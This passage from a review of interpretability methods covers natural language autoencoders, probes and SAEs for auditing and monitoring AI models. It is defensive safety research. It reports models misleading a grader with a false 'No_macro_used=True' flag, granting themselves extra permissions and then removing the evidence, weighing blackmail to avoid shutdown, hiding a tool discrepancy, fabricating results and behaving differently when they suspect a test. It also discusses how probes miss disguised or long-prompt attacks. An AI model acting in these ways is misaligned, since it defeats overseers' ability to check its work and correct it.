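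Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and varied its tools. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the model's training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read NLA descriptions of the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but that feature did not show the idea connecting the model's habits.

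The NLA's advantage is large, but an auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. When NLAs read a later layer, individual biases often appeared in their output, but reward models never did. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found. When auditors could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and adding an NLA did not help.

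The source of the NLA's information is also unclear. Its two halves began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained information from the invented documents. The experiments with invented people showed that a verbalizer can output information from its own weights, whether or not the target's activation contains it. This matters less than usual for this audit, because a secret the copies inherited is also in the target's weights. It would matter if the auditor wanted to know whether the model's activations represented reward models while it wrote the recipe.

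### Whether a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes state this suspicion in their written reasoning, but they could also have it without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It chose not to, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned a test. An NLA's description of that transcript included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

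To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

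By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed suspicion.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. First, they compared measured awareness in evaluations and in real use. Next, they computed a steering vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all of them. Finally, they had Claude rewrite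 the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that these manipulations would also change a state that represented something else, such as how artificial the prompt looks or whether it is formatted like a benchmark. This objection is serious for the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, because both change the text. It applies less easily to steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged, but the steering vector may represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that the current conversation is a test. Real requests formatted like benchmark questions would help separate these explanations. If the NLA's output also indicated awareness of testing on those requests, the NLA would probably be responding to the format.

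The percentages also depend on the arbitrary rule that one description in 50 is enough. Suppose one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent. The rule would then flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The low figure for claude.ai suggests that such errors are rarer than this, at least on ordinary conversations. The rule can miss awareness too. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model voiced it, because 50 random tokens seldom landed on the short passage where the model did so. Even descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions and not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes anything.

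Once an overseer suspects evaluation awareness, they can use other tools to look for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might work, or simply asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. But they caution that the model may work out the answer only when asked, and that it may lie.

Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, according to the system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. An attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The language-switching investigation with NLAs began during the same audit.

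Later audits turned up more suspicious cases. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* mentions that an early version of the same model also found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. According to the NLA's descriptions, it did this to avoid detection. When researchers applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 during training, the model sometimes seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned.

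A person could see from the script that the macro flag was false. The NLA added a claim about the model's intention that nobody can check against the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic also used interpretability tools for such questions in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and hedged most of the examples.

### Predicting what the model would do if something changed

The study by Karvonen and colleagues is the broadest test so far of whether tools like activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs help with prediction. None of the three improved on reading the transcript. The study's questions were generated largely automatically. A target model answered each of thousands of prompts 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out behaviour that seemed unexpected. Claude then ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

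These experiments supplied claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because each was a hypothesis the investigating model had chosen to test. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true and could use one of the tools up to five times.

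On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed the predictor's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and the settings. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same result, as did an overnight automated search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings. The tools did change individual predictions. They sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the target model had memorised, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped.

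Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same kinds of tool do well in auditing games. Training a model on a narrow secret leaves content in its activations that is missing from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place, such as a secret word that is active at the start of the model's reply. When behaviour arises naturally, though, its cause is often a feature of the prompt. In their example of the misread program, the parameter names "max" and "min" were already visible in the transcript. A description that mentions them adds little, because the predictor has to identify which of the many things in the prompt caused the behaviour.

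The language-switching case fits this explanation. Russian was prominent in the descriptions before anything in the prompt suggested it, and its source was in the training data. Decoders may therefore be most useful when a model draws on something that is not in the prompt.

The failure may also have occurred because the information about causes is in the model's weights or circuits and not in its activations, or because it is in the activations in a form that current tools don't bring out. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that a model had private access to the causes of its own behaviour.

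The study did not include ordinary probes, so it doesn't show that they would do any better. An overseer with access to the model can often run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost about one to two dollars. Prediction from activations would be more valuable where no clean experiment exists, such as when an overseer wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour.

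Bazzani and Mossing asked a narrower question of the same kind, whether a misleading hint caused a mistake. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3 8B. In the first 30, a black square marked the right option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether Qwen's answer changed. A language model then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the hint had influenced Qwen.

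Scores on this test rose during the first 100 rounds of the NLA's training and then stopped improving. Giving the NLA activations from other layers and positions did not help either. This is partly why Bazzani and Mossing doubt that activations contain much information about what a model would otherwise have done. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concerned whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

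Bazzani and Mossing also tested for fabrication, which concerns the model's present state. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the records as fake. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs. They also selected only invented passages, so the test doesn't measure how often an NLA would describe genuine records as fake.

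### Watching a model in use

Probes suit monitoring because a monitor has to read enormous amounts of text with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The experiments were on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

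A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), capturing the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request and a 0.067% delay when the model processed eight at once. An NLA that writes 500 tokens per activation would produce five million tokens to cover one layer of a 10,000-token transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for reading every token of transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens.

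Averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average saves money. With stretches of 256 tokens, the same transcript needs 40 descriptions, or about 20,000 tokens, which is still twice the length of the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made fabrications easier to detect when the stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage. It made a secret word harder to find, because the word was mainly detectable at a single position.

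The table shows the percentage error rates of two of the Gemini probes and a prompted language model. The simple probe averages a linear score over all the tokens in a prompt. The improved probe is the one Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments.

| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
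| Harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Requests disguised as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in the very long prompts because it averages scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and each of those tokens scores 9 points higher than the rest. The average score rises by only 100 × 9 / 900,000, or 0.001. The improved probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short attack can still trigger it.

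Using the highest token score also gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

False alarms matter a lot because attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, the improved probe, at its rates for short prompts, would catch about 91 of them and raise some 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

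They also tested a cascade, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. One combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. Oldfield and colleagues build a similar cascade into the probe itself. It computes a linear score first, then adds terms that multiply entries of the activation together, which take more compute, only if the probability is still close to 50%.

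These monitors need labelled data. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks for Gemini, and Oldfield and colleagues used about 87,000 labelled training examples. An NLA trains without labels, but someone still has to decide which descriptions should raise an alarm and check that decision, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by hand for evaluation awareness.

Setting a probe's threshold takes data as well. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes thresholds intended to keep false alarms within a chosen limit with 95% confidence. In one setting, there were only 23 independent harmless examples. Even if none of them had set off the alarm, the true rate could have been as high as

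1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 12%

so the method set no threshold for a limit of either 5% or 10%. More examples don't guarantee success. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, a threshold based on 100 examples and a 10% limit gave false alarms on 18.67% of the test cases.

Google's account shows that probes are practical for detecting certain harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that they can detect deception, since probes often generalise badly to new kinds of lie. The improved Gemini probe missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories, about twice as many as the language model.

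### How probes go stale

A probe's weights fit one version of a model, and developers keep updating their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse.

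Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning reduced it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile.

A monitor can catch substantially fewer high-stakes prompts even when its AUROC drops only slightly. Across all updates, the typical high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of high-stakes prompts it caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

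After fine-tuning, the information a probe uses is usually still present but lies in a different direction. Suppose lies and honest answers differ by 4 units along the probe's weights w. If fine-tuning rotates this difference by 60 degrees, only 4 × cos 60° = 2 units remain along w, though a new probe could still detect all 4. In a sample of Duan's cases, retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

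Duan also tried a repair that needs no new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70.

Dingeto found faster drift in small models that were still in training. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps, and a similar map restored it in all nine cases tested. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed them. The repair takes little compute, but someone has to keep the old activations and notice that the probe has stopped working. NLAs could also become outdated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs transfer well between fine-tuned versions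 of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto's alternative is to change the target model. The method, called RECAP, attaches linear probes to the model during training and adds their errors to its loss:

L = L_text + w L_probes

L_text measures how badly the model predicts text, L_probes measures how badly the probes predict some chosen content, and w sets the weight given to L_probes. Because training adjusts the model as well as the probes, the model learns to represent the chosen content in a way that a linear probe can read.

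The main experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and the chosen content was whether particular words had occurred in the recent text. Dingeto then fitted new probes, since the attached ones might have adapted to the model in ways that no other probe could use. With 64 chosen words, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.95 or more, compared with at most 0.80 for a model without RECAP. The model's own predictions were barely worse with 64 words but noticeably worse with 512. In an early version with 512 words, the attached probes had learned to output "absent" almost every time, so their errors looked low even though a new probe could not recover the content.

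Dingeto also trained an NLA on this model and used a new probe to check the NLA's claims about which words were in the text. The probe scored true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Rewriting an explanation does not change the activation that the probe reads. When explanations were altered to deceive, the probe with RECAP still separated true claims from false ones well, while the probe without RECAP did no better than chance.

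This protection covers only the chosen content. RECAP gave no advantage for other words, so an overseer still has to know in advance what to look for. The readable content also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer keeps the extra loss or restores it regularly. Altering the activation at that point barely changed the model's behaviour, so the content can be readable without the model using it. The claims in this experiment were about words in the input, which an overseer could check by reading the input. Keeping deceptive intentions readable would be much more valuable, but a developer would first need reliable labels for them.

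### Proposing with a decoder and checking with something else

Dingeto concludes that the verbalizer should propose claims and a probe should verify them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend checking a verbalizer's claims with other methods. In one of their cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the discrepancy.

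The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first point. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

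Šekrst and Geld reply that this kind of advice is sound "exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can check a claim about arithmetic or faulty training data, but for a hidden objective in a released model there may be no known truth to check against. This is a good reason to distrust an unverified description of a model's motives, but an intervention can test such a description without direct access to the motive. If an NLA indicates that a model is behaving well because it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion should change what the model does. If the behavior doesn't change, the description was probably wrong about the cause. A change would be weaker evidence that the description is right, since steering can affect other things.

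The two tools can also divide the work according to how much compute each needs. An auditor could run an NLA on a small sample of transcripts, notice an unexpected recurring theme, and collect examples of it. Checkervarty's results suggest that a probe might need only a few of these examples to improve considerably. The probe could then read every token, and a language model could review its alarms. The NLA would identify new themes, which the probe can't do alone, but only those that appear in the sample and that the NLA can put into words.
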